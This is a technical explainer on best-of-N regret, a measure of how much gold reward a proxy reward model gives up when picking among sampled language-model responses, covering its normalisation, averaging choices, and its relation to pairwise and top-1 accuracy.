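# Best-of-N regret: measuring how much gold reward a proxy reward model loses when it picks among sampled responses

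## What happens when a reward model picks one answer out of many?

Best-of-N regret measures how well a reward model chooses among responses. A language model writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the response with the highest score is selected. The regret is how far the selected response falls short of the best response in the set, as measured by a more trusted score.

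A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a layer that has a single output. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply, and asking people to judge every response would cost too much. Developers therefore collect human judgements on a limited number of responses and train the reward model on them so that it can score the rest.

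The judgements nearly always come as pairs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, showed hired labellers two summaries of the same post and asked which was better, and released 64,832 such comparisons. They then trained the reward model to make this quantity small, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

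Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss is based on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the gap between two scores determines the probability that a person will choose one item over the other. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance, and a lead of two points to 88%. The loss depends only on this gap, so adding ten to every score would not change it, and a score of 2.3 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

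Reward models have two main uses. The first is selecting the highest-scoring response from several samples. The second is training, in which a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often PPO (proximal policy optimisation), adjusts the language model in many small steps so that its responses score higher. The language model is then called the policy. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the policy drifted from the model they had started with, partly to stop it from producing text unlike anything the reward model had seen in training.

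### Best-of-N sampling on one prompt

Selection is the simpler use of a reward model and the one that best-of-N regret concerns. Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue? Answer for a ten-year-old" and N is 4. The language model answers four times, independently, and the answers differ because it samples its words at random. The reward model scores each answer, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The proxy reward is the score from the reward model under test, and the gold reward is the score that the evaluator treats as the truth. The numbers below are invented.

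| Candidate | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: short and correct | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| B: correct, too technical for a child | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C: long and friendly, one muddled sentence | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| D: blames the reflection of the sea | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Best-of-N sampling returns C, which is a decent answer but worse than A. This mistake is realistic because reward models often favor longer answers. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on edits that improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, whereas human evaluators chose it 76.4% of the time.

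Best-of-N sampling changes the distribution of responses that reach the user without changing the language model itself, and N controls the size of that change. With N = 1, the reward model has no influence. With N = 1,024, it picks one response from the extreme top of its scale and discards the other 1,023. People describe N as selection pressure because a larger N gives the user more of whatever the reward model scores highly, good or bad.

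The usual way to put a number on the pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become. The unit is the nat. For best-of-N sampling the standard formula is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

and it takes only a few lines to derive. Replace each response by its percentile u under the proxy reward, so that u runs from 0 for the worst response the model could write to 1 for the best. One random response has a uniformly distributed percentile. The highest of N has a percentile below u only if all N do, which happens with probability u^N, so its density is N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is then the average of log N + (N − 1)·log u under that density. The average of log u is −1/N, and the formula follows.

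| N | Average percentile of the pick, by proxy reward | log N − (N−1)/N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 nats |
| 32 | 97% | 2.50 nats |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 5.93 nats |

Optimization pressure therefore grows slowly with N, while sampling compute grows in proportion to N. Once N is large, each doubling adds about 0.7 nats of KL divergence.

The derivation assumes that responses never repeat, and for some years the literature treated the formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. However large N becomes, best-of-N sampling can at most return the good answer every time, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 2.50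 at N = 32 and grows without limit. They also showed that if no single response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is tiny for long free text at moderate N but can be large for a multiple-choice question. Youssef Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) likewise lists the expression as a bound. When a chart has this KL on its horizontal axis, it is therefore safest to read the axis as a relabelling of N.

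### Pairwise accuracy

A developer still needs a way to choose between reward models. The most direct test would be to train a policy against each candidate and compare the resulting policies. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) write in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that people avoid this test because it is expensive and because, when a trained policy misbehaves, they can't tell whether the cause is a bad reward model or a training run that went wrong.

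Pairwise accuracy is an alternative measure that takes less compute because it needs no sampling or training. It uses pairs of responses for which the better one is known, and it is the fraction of pairs in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. In the sky example, the proxy orders five of the six possible pairs as the gold reward does and gets only A against C wrong, so its pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. The measure also suits reward models that were trained on pairs.

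*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first common test of this kind for reward models. Before it, developers checked their models on held-out preference data, where human disagreement limited accuracy to about 60% to 70%. Lambert and colleagues built pairs in which one response was better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other, so a good reward model should get every pair right. Random guessing scores 50%. They ranked more than 80 models, and the benchmark was adopted quickly but soon became less useful. By May 2025, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the top models scored above 95%, and some pairs contained giveaways, such as correct mathematical answers formatted differently from the incorrect ones.

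*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) moved closer to selection. For most prompts, it gave the reward model one correct response and three incorrect ones and counted a success only if the correct one ranked first, which lowers the score for random guessing to 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on its predecessor. Some form of accuracy is still the usual measure. For example, *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) evaluates on five benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, a collection of 16,038 preference pairs, and JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs.

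All these tests count right and wrong choices, so picking a slightly worse response counts the same as picking a much worse one. Accounting for the difference requires a score for how good each response is, including the ones the reward model didn't pick.

### A reward model in place of the human

Getting that knowledge from people is hard. Human judgements are noisy, so estimating even a single point on a curve at N = 1,000 requires people to judge the response the proxy picked from a thousand candidates for many prompts. Stiennon and colleagues did this kind of measurement on a small scale in 2020. They optimised summarisation policies to different degrees against one reward model and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation raised the labellers' approval, but further optimisation lowered it while the approval predicted by the reward model did not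 fall. Under the strongest optimisation, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the experiment affordable by taking the humans out. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had already trained on human preferences for its InstructGPT work, and declared its scores to be the truth. This was the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs and trained smaller reward models on the others, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. These were the proxies, and they stood to the gold model as an ordinary reward model stands to the people whose choices it learned from. The difference is that the truth was now a program, so the researchers could look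 up the gold reward of any response, as often as they liked. (The gold model is still not a person. Gao and colleagues warned that reward models resemble one another, so results against a gold model may not carry over to human judgement.)

They then applied pressure, by best-of-N sampling or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores. The proxy reward kept rising, as it must under best-of-N sampling, where each increase in N picks a higher maximum. The gold reward rose with it at first, then flattened, and then fell. This is overoptimisation: a fall in gold reward while the proxy reward goes on rising. For best-of-N sampling a simple curve fitted the gold reward well,

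R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √KL

where R is the gain over the original model. α is the slope at the start, and β is the rate at which further pressure eats the gain away. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β the selected responses are worse than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues chose this form on data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only afterwards ran the experiment at N = 60,000, about 10 nats, where the prediction held up. Since so many curves can be made to fit after the fact, this is the most convincing part of the result. β shrank smoothly as the proxies grew, so larger proxies stood up to the pressure better.

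Well-behaved random noise in the proxy reward doesn't explain why the gold reward falls instead of levelling off. If the proxy reward is the gold reward plus such noise, selecting for a high proxy reward selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to their variances. When the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold, so the proxy overestimates the improvement, but the gold reward still rises. Gao and colleagues concluded that the decline must have another cause, and attributed most of it to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps, and a large N makes these overlong answers more likely to be sampled and picked.

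Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the pattern qualitatively with openly available models, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They also tested a version with a quarter of the training labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human annotators. When they trained five proxies and scored each response by the lowest of the five scores, they saw no overoptimisation under best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, so the fall in gold reward is not inevitable.

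*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same set-up to study how much extra preference data helps. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the study tried values of N up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward reached. That peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000. More data therefore raises the point at which selection stops helping, but not by much. The exact form of the growth is uncertain, because a plain logarithm fits about as well for the smallest proxy, but both fit far better than a straight line.

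A curve of average gold reward against N doesn't show why the reward stops rising. If the curve is flat by N = 1,024, the language model may have had nothing better to offer, in which case no reward model could have helped. Or the 1,024 candidates may have included much better responses that the proxy didn't pick. We can tell these cases apart by scoring every candidate with the gold model, not only the winner. In the sky example, the best candidate has a gold reward of 0.9 and the proxy's pick has 0.7, a loss of 0.2. Best-of-N regret rescales this difference so that different prompts can be compared.

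## How is the loss computed and put on a common scale?

Gold reward models have no agreed unit, so a raw loss means little by itself. A loss of 0.2, as in the sky example, is large if the candidates' gold rewards lie within 0.3 of one another and trivial if they spread over 50 points. Dividing the loss by the gain in gold reward from picking the best candidate instead of a random one puts it on a common scale.

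For one prompt with N candidates, let g_pick be the gold reward of the candidate with the highest proxy reward, g_best the highest gold reward among the candidates, and g_mean their average gold reward. Then

raw regret = g_best − g_pick

recovery = (g_pick − g_mean) / (g_best − g_mean)

normalised regret = 1 − recovery = (g_best − g_pick) / (g_best − g_mean)

The proxy reward affects the three numbers only by determining which candidate is picked. Doubling or cubing every proxy reward leaves the same candidate on top, so none of the numbers change.

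Suppose five candidates have gold rewards of 10, 6, 5, 4 and 0, so the mean is 5 and the best is 10. The table gives the result for each possible pick.

| Gold reward of the pick | Raw regret | Recovery | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 10 | −1 | 2 |

Suppose the proxy picks the response worth 6, the second best of five. Random choice would have given 5 on average and the best response was worth five points more than that, so the proxy gained one point of a possible five. Recovery is 0.2 and normalised regret is 0.8, despite the pick's high rank. In the sky example, the mean gold reward was 0.4 and the best was 0.9, so the proxy's pick, worth 0.7, has a recovery of 0.6.

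### Why the scale runs from the mean to the best

The recoveries in the table average exactly zero, as they do for any set of candidates, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. A proxy whose choice doesn't depend on the responses therefore has an expected recovery of 0 for any prompt, language model or N. Negative recovery means that the user would have done better, on average, with a single unselected response, which also takes less compute to sample.

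Setting zero at the worst candidate would be less useful because the score for random choice would vary between prompts. With the best candidate at 1, random choice scores 0.5 in the example above, 0.2 if the gold rewards are 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, and 0.8 if they are 10, 10, 10, 10, 0. A proxy that scored 0.6 could therefore be well above chance on one prompt and well below it on another.

Because recovery is measured against the mean gold reward, it can be negative even when the proxy picks the second-best candidate. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, describes four candidates with gold rewards of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the proxy gives all four the same score and a random draw settles the tie, the expected gold reward is the mean, about 0.74, and expected recovery is 0. A proxy that picks the second-best candidate gets 0.70, for a recovery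 of −0.27. This is worse than chance because the best candidate pulls the mean above the other three, so recovery on such a prompt depends almost entirely on picking that candidate.

One terrible candidate has the opposite effect. If the 0 in the five-candidate example is changed to −90, the mean falls to −13, and the pick worth 6 has a recovery of 0.83 instead of 0.2, although the proxy's choice is the same. The increase is reasonable in one sense, because a random choice would have a one-in-five chance of picking the terrible candidate, which the proxy avoided. But it also means that an evaluator can raise recovery by adding obviously bad responses. Landesberg's data included a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, and the main analysis left these responses out. A separate test on pairs included them in 500 of its 7,000 pairs, and Landesberg notes that they inflated recovery.

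Recovery reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the proxy picks the best of the five candidates, even if all five are bad. It therefore doesn't measure the quality of the response the user receives, so an evaluator who cares about that should also report the average gold reward of the picks.

When candidates tie on proxy reward, Landesberg picks one at random, which amounts to using the average gold reward of the tied candidates as g_pick. Many programs instead take the first tied candidate in the list. If the responses are stored from best to worst, a proxy that gives every response the same score would then have perfect recovery.

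### What happens if the gold reward changes scale

Multiply every gold reward by a positive number a and add a constant b. The constant cancels in each difference, and a cancels between the numerator and the denominator:

(a·g_pick + b − a·g_mean − b) / (a·g_best + b − a·g_mean − b) = (g_pick − g_mean) / (g_best − g_mean)

So recovery is the same whether the gold reward runs from 0 to 1 or from −40 to 60. When recovery is computed for each prompt separately, a and b can differ between prompts. This helps when the gold reward comes from a reward model trained on pairs. The training loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so the scores can have a different arbitrary offset for each prompt. These offsets would change a plain average of gold rewards, but they don't affect per-prompt recovery.

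Stretching the scale unevenly does change recovery. Squaring the five gold rewards gives 100, 36, 25, 16 and 0. The order is the same and the proxy's pick is still second, but the mean is now 35.4 and recovery falls from 0.2 to 0.01. Taking square roots instead raises recovery to 0.40.

Recovery therefore requires gold rewards on a scale where the step from 5 to 6 is worth about as much as the step from 9 to 10. A ranking of the candidates isn't enough. In comparing ways to test a reward model, Wen and colleagues mark the measures that need an absolute score for every response and note that such scores may not be available in practice. Evaluators also often transform the scores, for example by turning a reward model's output into a probability with the logistic function. This compresses differences near the top and bottom of the scale, so two evaluators with the same gold model and the same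 picks can report different recoveries if only one of them applies the logistic function.

### The range, and prompts where all candidates tie

Recovery can't exceed 1, because g_pick can't exceed g_best. The lower limit takes one more step. Let D be the gap between the best and the mean, and suppose the pick lies w below the mean. The deviations of all N candidates sum to zero, so the other N − 1 candidates must lie above the mean by a total of w. None of them can be more than D above it. Hence w is at most (N − 1)D, and

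−(N − 1) ≤ recovery ≤ 1

Normalised regret therefore runs from 0 to N. Recovery reaches its lower limit when the proxy picks the one bad response and all the others are equally good. With gold rewards of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, the mean is 8 and D is 2, so picking the 0 gives a recovery of −8/2 = −4. With two candidates that differ in gold reward, recovery can only be 1 or −1. With 1,024 candidates, a single prompt can score −1,023, which would cancel perfect scores on a thousand other prompts in a simple average.

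The asymmetry matters most when the gold reward is a correctness check that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If k of the N candidates are right, a right pick has a recovery of 1 and a wrong pick has −k/(N − k). With N = 4, a wrong pick scores −1/3 when one candidate is right and −3 when three are right. It makes sense to penalise a mistake more when it was harder to make, but the penalty may be larger than the evaluator wants.

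When all candidates have the same gold reward, the best equals the mean, so recovery is 0/0, which is undefined. This rarely happens with a gold reward model, whose scores have many decimal places, but it is common with correctness checks, because every candidate is right on an easy problem and wrong on a very hard one. An evaluator can drop these prompts, count them as 1 because the proxy lost nothing, or count them as 0 because it gained nothing. If 40 of 100 prompts tie and average recovery on the other 60 is 0.5, the three rules give overall averages of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. Dropping the ties seems most defensible, because the proxy's decision had no effect on those prompts, but the evaluator should report how many there were.

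### The same formula under other names

Two papers contain this measure, and they name it differently. Wen and colleagues start from whole policies. With J(π) as the average gold reward of a policy π, they define its policy regret as

policy regret = (J_max − J(π)) / (J_max − J_min)

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest averages that any policy could reach while staying within a given KL divergence of the original model. This puts 0 at the best reachable policy and 1 at the worst. They regard it as too hard to compute, since nobody has access to the best policy and the KL divergence is hard to control. In its place they use the normalised drop ratio,

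normalised drop ratio = (J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π\*) − J(π₀))

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the policy optimised against the proxy, and π\* is a policy optimised with identical settings against the gold reward. The drop ratio uses the unoptimised model as its reference, while policy regret uses the worst policy. The direction is also reversed, so a perfect policy has a drop ratio of 1 but a policy regret of 0.

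Wen and colleagues needed a scale-free number because ten reward models took turns at being the gold model, and each had its own scale. Their ratio covers both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. In the second case, J(π₀) is what an unselected response earns on average, J(π) is what the proxy's picks earn, and J(π\*) is what the picks would earn if the gold model did the picking. That is recovery, with the averages taken over prompts before the division. (Under reinforcement learning the correspondence is looser. π\* is then just the result of one training run, so a policy trained on the proxy could in principle beat it and have a ratio above 1. Under best-of-N sampling from the same candidates this can't happen.)

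Wen and colleagues give the formula for a single prompt in their appendix, under the name Bo5. The proxy chooses one of five responses, and its score is the gold reward of that choice minus the mean gold reward of the five, divided by the best gold reward minus the mean. They then average the scores over prompts. Bo5 and the drop ratio are nearly the same calculation, but Wen and colleagues use Bo5 as a test of the reward model, alongside several correlation coefficients, and the drop ratio as the outcome that such a test should predict.

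Wen and colleagues call the drop ratio a measure of policy regret, which is confusing because a higher ratio means a smaller loss. They found that accuracy rises with the ratio, so more accurate reward models tend to go with smaller losses. But their first finding begins "RM evaluation accuracy is positively related to policy regret", which, taken literally, would mean that more accurate reward models lead to worse policies. Their abstract gives the correct direction, reporting a weak positive correlation between accuracy and downstream performance.

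Landesberg calls the measure recovery and writes it as a percentage. The proxy in that study is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade responses, and the gold reward is a stored reference score for each response. Recovery is the gain in expected gold reward from the judge's picks over random picks, divided by the gain from perfect picks over random picks. The main result is a recovery of 21.0%, which means the judge delivered about a fifth of the improvement possible with perfect selection. In this version the candidates may come from different language models, because the formula doesn't require a common source.

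Neither paper calls its formula "best-of-N regret", so it is safer to treat the phrase as a description than as a standard term. Readers who meet it elsewhere should check whether it means the raw difference or a ratio, and what the denominator of any ratio is. "Normalised regret" is no more specific. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses it for simulated agents that learn what a person wants from demonstrations and comparisons. There, regret is the difference in true reward between optimising the true reward and optimising the learned one, and it doesn't involve sampling N responses.

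### Averaging over many prompts

An evaluation covers hundreds or thousands of prompts, whose results can be combined in two ways. Per-prompt averaging computes recovery for each prompt and averages the results, as in Bo5. Pooled averaging divides the total gain over the mean by the total available gain, as Landesberg does. The two methods can lead to different conclusions even about whether the proxy is better than chance.

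| | Mean | Best | Pick | Gain over mean | Available gain | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −1 |

Per-prompt averaging gives (0.8 − 1)/2 = −0.1, which is slightly worse than random choice. Pooled averaging gives 7.9/10.1 = 0.78, which is more than three quarters of the available gain over random choice.

The reason for the gap is the weighting. If D is the available gain on a prompt, the gain over the mean is D times that prompt's recovery, so

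pooled recovery = (sum of D × recovery) / (sum of D)

Pooled averaging thus weights each prompt's recovery in proportion to how much the choice mattered, so prompt 1 counts a hundred times as much as prompt 2. Random choice still averages zero under either rule. Prompts where all candidates tie need no special treatment under pooling, because they add nothing to either sum. Wen and colleagues describe Bo5 as a special case of the drop ratio, which is right for one prompt. With several prompts, the two measures differ because they average and divide in a different order.

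Pooling is also easy to interpret when the gold reward is a correctness check. The average gold reward of the picks is the share of prompts answered correctly after selection, the average of the means is the share answered correctly by a single random response, and the average of the best is the share of prompts with at least one correct candidate. Suppose that N is 4 and there are two prompts. The first has three correct candidates and the proxy picks the wrong one. The second has one correct candidate and the proxy finds it. Per-prompt averaging gives (−3 + 1)/2 = −1, which makes the proxy look much worse than random choice. Pooled recovery is 0, the same as random choice, because the proxy got one of the two prompts right and random choice would also have got 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 right on average.

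The objection to pooling is that it assumes a one-point gap in gold score means the same thing on every prompt. If the gold model's scores vary widely on coding prompts and narrowly on poetry prompts, the coding prompts dominate the pooled result, whether or not the choice of response mattered more there. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, argue that raw scores from reward models trained on preferences are not comparable across prompts, because the training captures only relative preferences within each prompt. This is clearly true of the level of the scores, which cancels out of pooled recovery anyway, but less clearly true of the differences between them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that leads by one point should be preferred equally often on any prompt, so a one-point gap has a common meaning if the gold model's scores match people's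 choices about equally well on all prompts. The evaluator would have to check whether a particular gold model is that well calibrated.

Per-prompt averaging doesn't depend on a common scale, but it gives full weight to prompts like the second one in the table, where the candidates differ by about a tenth of a point. That difference may be smaller than the error in the gold reward, and the −1 may be pure noise. A sensible fix is to leave out prompts whose available gain falls below some minimum, which the evaluator should choose before looking at the results. With a minimum of 0.5, only prompt 1 remains in the example and both rules give 0.8.

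Pooled recovery is probably the better main figure for most purposes, since it corresponds to the total improvement users receive and a few tiny denominators can't distort it. Per-prompt recovery is better when the gold scale plainly differs between prompts, for instance when different graders marked different subjects. Once the candidates have gold rewards, reporting both requires no further grading, and a large difference between them is a sign that a small group of prompts is dominating one of the numbers.

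### Related scales

Other fields face the same problem of choosing from a list on the basis of imperfect scores. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded data, without acting in the environment. A developer typically trains many policies with different settings, ranks them by some estimate, and can afford to try only the top K in the real environment. Regret@K is the shortfall of the best policy among those K compared with the best of all the policies. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, use an inverted and normalised version:

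(value of the best policy among the top K − value of the worst policy) / (value of the best policy − value of the worst policy)

With K = 1, this has the same structure as best-of-N selection, with policies in place of responses. The direction of the scale is again easy to misread, because the formula is labeled Regret@K even though 1 is perfect. Because the scale starts at the worst policy, a score has to be compared with what random selection would get. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov included random selection in their comparison, and it was often competitive with the other methods when K was small, and sometimes the best.

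Active preference learning asks which pairs of responses are worth sending to human labellers when labels are expensive. To test their method, Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, trained reward models on the pairs that different methods selected, let each reward model choose among eight responses to 1,000 prompts, and scored the choices with two larger reward models. They report

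relative improvement = (new method − baseline) / (baseline − random choice)

where each term is an average gold reward. The best candidate doesn't appear. If the new method has a pooled recovery of R₁ and the baseline has R₂, the available gain cancels and the formula reduces to R₁/R₂ − 1. An improvement of 100% can therefore mean a step from 0.4 to 0.8 or one from 0.02 to 0.04, and the percentage explodes when the baseline is barely better than chance.

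Zhao and Jun also discuss a measure from earlier work in their field, the suboptimality gap, which is raw regret on the single worst prompt. In the averaging example it would be 2, the loss on prompt 1. They object that it covers only the worst case and that it ignores the ranking below the top response. A reward model that picks the best of three responses but can't rank the other two has a gap of zero. The second objection also applies to recovery. It matters if the reward model will be used for something that depends on the whole ranking, but much less if it will only be used to pick one response.

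Ranks can be used even when the differences between rewards aren't meaningful. Jacobson and colleagues sampled 960 responses per prompt and replaced each reward by its rank from the bottom divided by 961, which estimates the probability that a fresh response would score lower. They ranked responses under the same reward model that did the selecting, because they were studying how many responses to sample. Applying the same transformation to the gold reward would give a measure that doesn't change when the reward scale is stretched unevenly. Wen and colleagues test another rank-based measure, the reciprocal of the pick's gold rank, which is 1 for the best candidate, 1/2 for the second, and so on. However, ranks treat near-ties and large gaps the same. For rewards that are already comparable across prompts, such as correctness, Jacobson and colleagues note that leaving them untransformed maximises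 average accuracy.

The table below compares these scales on one choice. The proxy has picked the response with a gold reward of 6 from five responses with gold rewards of 10, 6, 5, 4 and 0. The normalised rank treats these five responses as the whole pool.

| Scale | This pick | Perfect pick | Random choice, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw regret | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Normalised regret | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
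| Recovery | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss divided by best minus worst | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Inverted regret@1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reciprocal of gold rank | 0.5 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Normalised gold rank | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.5 |

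## What does regret show that accuracy does not?

With two candidates per prompt and per-prompt averaging, regret shows nothing new. As long as the two gold rewards differ, recovery is 1 for picking the better response and −1 for picking the worse one. A proxy that is right on a share p of the prompts therefore has an average recovery of p − (1 − p), which means

recovery = 2 × accuracy − 1

normalised regret = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

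An accuracy of 50% corresponds to a recovery of 0, and an accuracy of 80% to a recovery of 0.6. The identity also holds for pairs that the proxy scores equally, if a random draw breaks the tie and accuracy counts it as half a success.

Pooled averaging does add something, because each prompt then counts in proportion to the difference between its two gold rewards:

pooled recovery = 2 × (gold differences on correctly ordered pairs / all gold differences) − 1

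Suppose a proxy chooses between two responses to each of ten prompts. The two responses differ by 0.1 points of gold reward on nine of the prompts and by 5 points on the tenth. A proxy that chooses wrongly on only one of the nine has an accuracy of 90% and a pooled recovery of 0.97. A proxy that chooses wrongly on only the tenth also has an accuracy of 90%, but its pooled recovery is −0.69.

Landesberg's test on 7,000 pairs of responses provides real data for checking the identity. The judge was the August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5, which compared the responses in two ways. In pointwise judging, it graded each response separately on a scale from 0 to 100, and the response with the higher grade won. In pairwise judging, it saw both responses together and answered A, B or tie.

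| | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with gold, ties left out | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with gold, ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery predicted by the identity | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| Recovery reported | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The match is closer than Landesberg's definition of recovery would predict. That definition uses pooled averaging, which gives more weight to pairs with larger gold differences. The pairwise judge was also more accurate on those pairs, with accuracy rising from 66.3% on small differences to 94.1% on large ones, so recovery should have been above 61.2%. The most likely explanation is that the figures in this test are averages over pairs, without that weighting. If so, the rise in recovery from 21% to 61% is the same finding as the rise in agreement from 60.5% to 80.6%, on a scale that makes it look larger.

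The table also shows how much "accuracy" depends on the treatment of ties. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts the proxy as right about a pair only if it orders the two responses as the gold reward does, or ties them when the gold reward does. By that definition the pointwise judge would score below 40%. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) instead counts half an error when only one of the two rewards ties the pair. For selection, counting a tie as half is the sensible choice because it matches the average result of a random draw.

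### Three proxies and five candidates

With more than two candidates, accuracy and regret can put proxies in opposite orders. Suppose three proxies rank the earlier five candidates, which have gold rewards of 10, 6, 5, 4 and 0.

| Gold rewards in the proxy's order, top first | Pairwise accuracy | Best candidate picked? | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 4, 5, 6 | 40% | yes | 0 |
| 0, 10, 6, 5, 4 | 60% | no | 2 |
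| 6, 10, 5, 4, 0 | 90% | no | 0.8 |

The proxy with the lowest accuracy picks the best response. It gets six of the ten pairs wrong, but all six are among responses that the user never sees. The proxy with 60% accuracy ranks the worst response first and orders the other four correctly, so the user gets the worst response. Accuracy gives every pair the same weight, even though the user sees only the response the proxy ranks first.

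The disagreement between accuracy and regret can grow with N. The best candidate appears in N − 1 of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs, or 2/N of them. A proxy that ranks the best candidate first and reverses the order of the others therefore has an accuracy of 2/N and no regret. A proxy that ranks the worst candidate first and orders the others correctly has an accuracy of 1 − 2/N and the largest possible regret. With 100 candidates, these accuracies are 2% and 98%.

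Regret also depends on how much gold reward an error loses. The proxy in the last row makes a single mistake, swapping the top two candidates, and loses 4 points of gold reward. If the second-best candidate had a gold reward of 9.9 instead of 6, the same mistake would lose 0.1 points. Accuracy would still be 90%, but normalised regret would fall from 0.8 to 0.02.

These rankings are artificial. A real proxy's mistakes are usually spread over the whole list, so higher accuracy tends to come with lower regret. Wen and colleagues tested all pairings of their ten reward models as proxy and gold model, and found a rank correlation of 0.75 between accuracy on the RewardBench pairs and the normalised drop ratio under best-of-N sampling. This correlation is strong, but proxies with similar accuracy could still differ noticeably in how much of the possible gain they delivered.

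### Top-1 accuracy

Accuracy and regret disagree less when accuracy counts only the proxy's top pick. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which that pick is the gold-best candidate. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests 24 reward model configurations, reports it as "best-of-N accuracy" alongside pairwise accuracy. Each item has one preferred response and three rejected ones, as do most items in RewardBench 2.

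Top-1 accuracy is a stricter test than pairwise accuracy, but how much stricter depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose each item has one preferred response and three rejected ones, and a reward model gets 90% of the comparisons between preferred and rejected responses right. If all its errors come from ranking the preferred response last on 10% of the items, its top-1 accuracy is also 90%. If each failed item contains only one error, 30% of the items fail and top-1 accuracy is 70%. Other distributions of the errors give a top-1 accuracy between 70% and 90%.

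When exactly one of N candidates is right and all the others are equally wrong, top-1 accuracy determines regret. A right pick then has a recovery of 1 and a wrong pick has −1/(N − 1), so

recovery = (N × top-1 accuracy − 1) / (N − 1)

With four candidates, a top-1 accuracy of 70% corresponds to a recovery of 0.6. Computing regret on such a test set only rescales top-1 accuracy so that random choice scores 0.

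Unlike top-1 accuracy, regret reflects how much worse a wrong pick is than the best response. In the example with five candidates, one proxy picks the response worth 6 and another picks the response worth 0. Both have a top-1 accuracy of zero, but regret is 0.8 for the first and 2 for the second.

Regret and accuracy also differ when several candidates are about equally good. Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model*, give an example from outside language models. They used five models that predict whether a student will drop out of an online computer science course. For each student, they trained selectors to choose the model that had given the highest probability to what the student did. The selectors' raw regret was the share of students for whom they chose a model that was wrong when another was right.

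| Selector | Agreement with the target | Raw regret |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | 36% | 0.101 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 51% | 0.094 |
| Behavioural cloning | 51% | 0.089 |
| Always the strongest single model | not reported | 0.059 |

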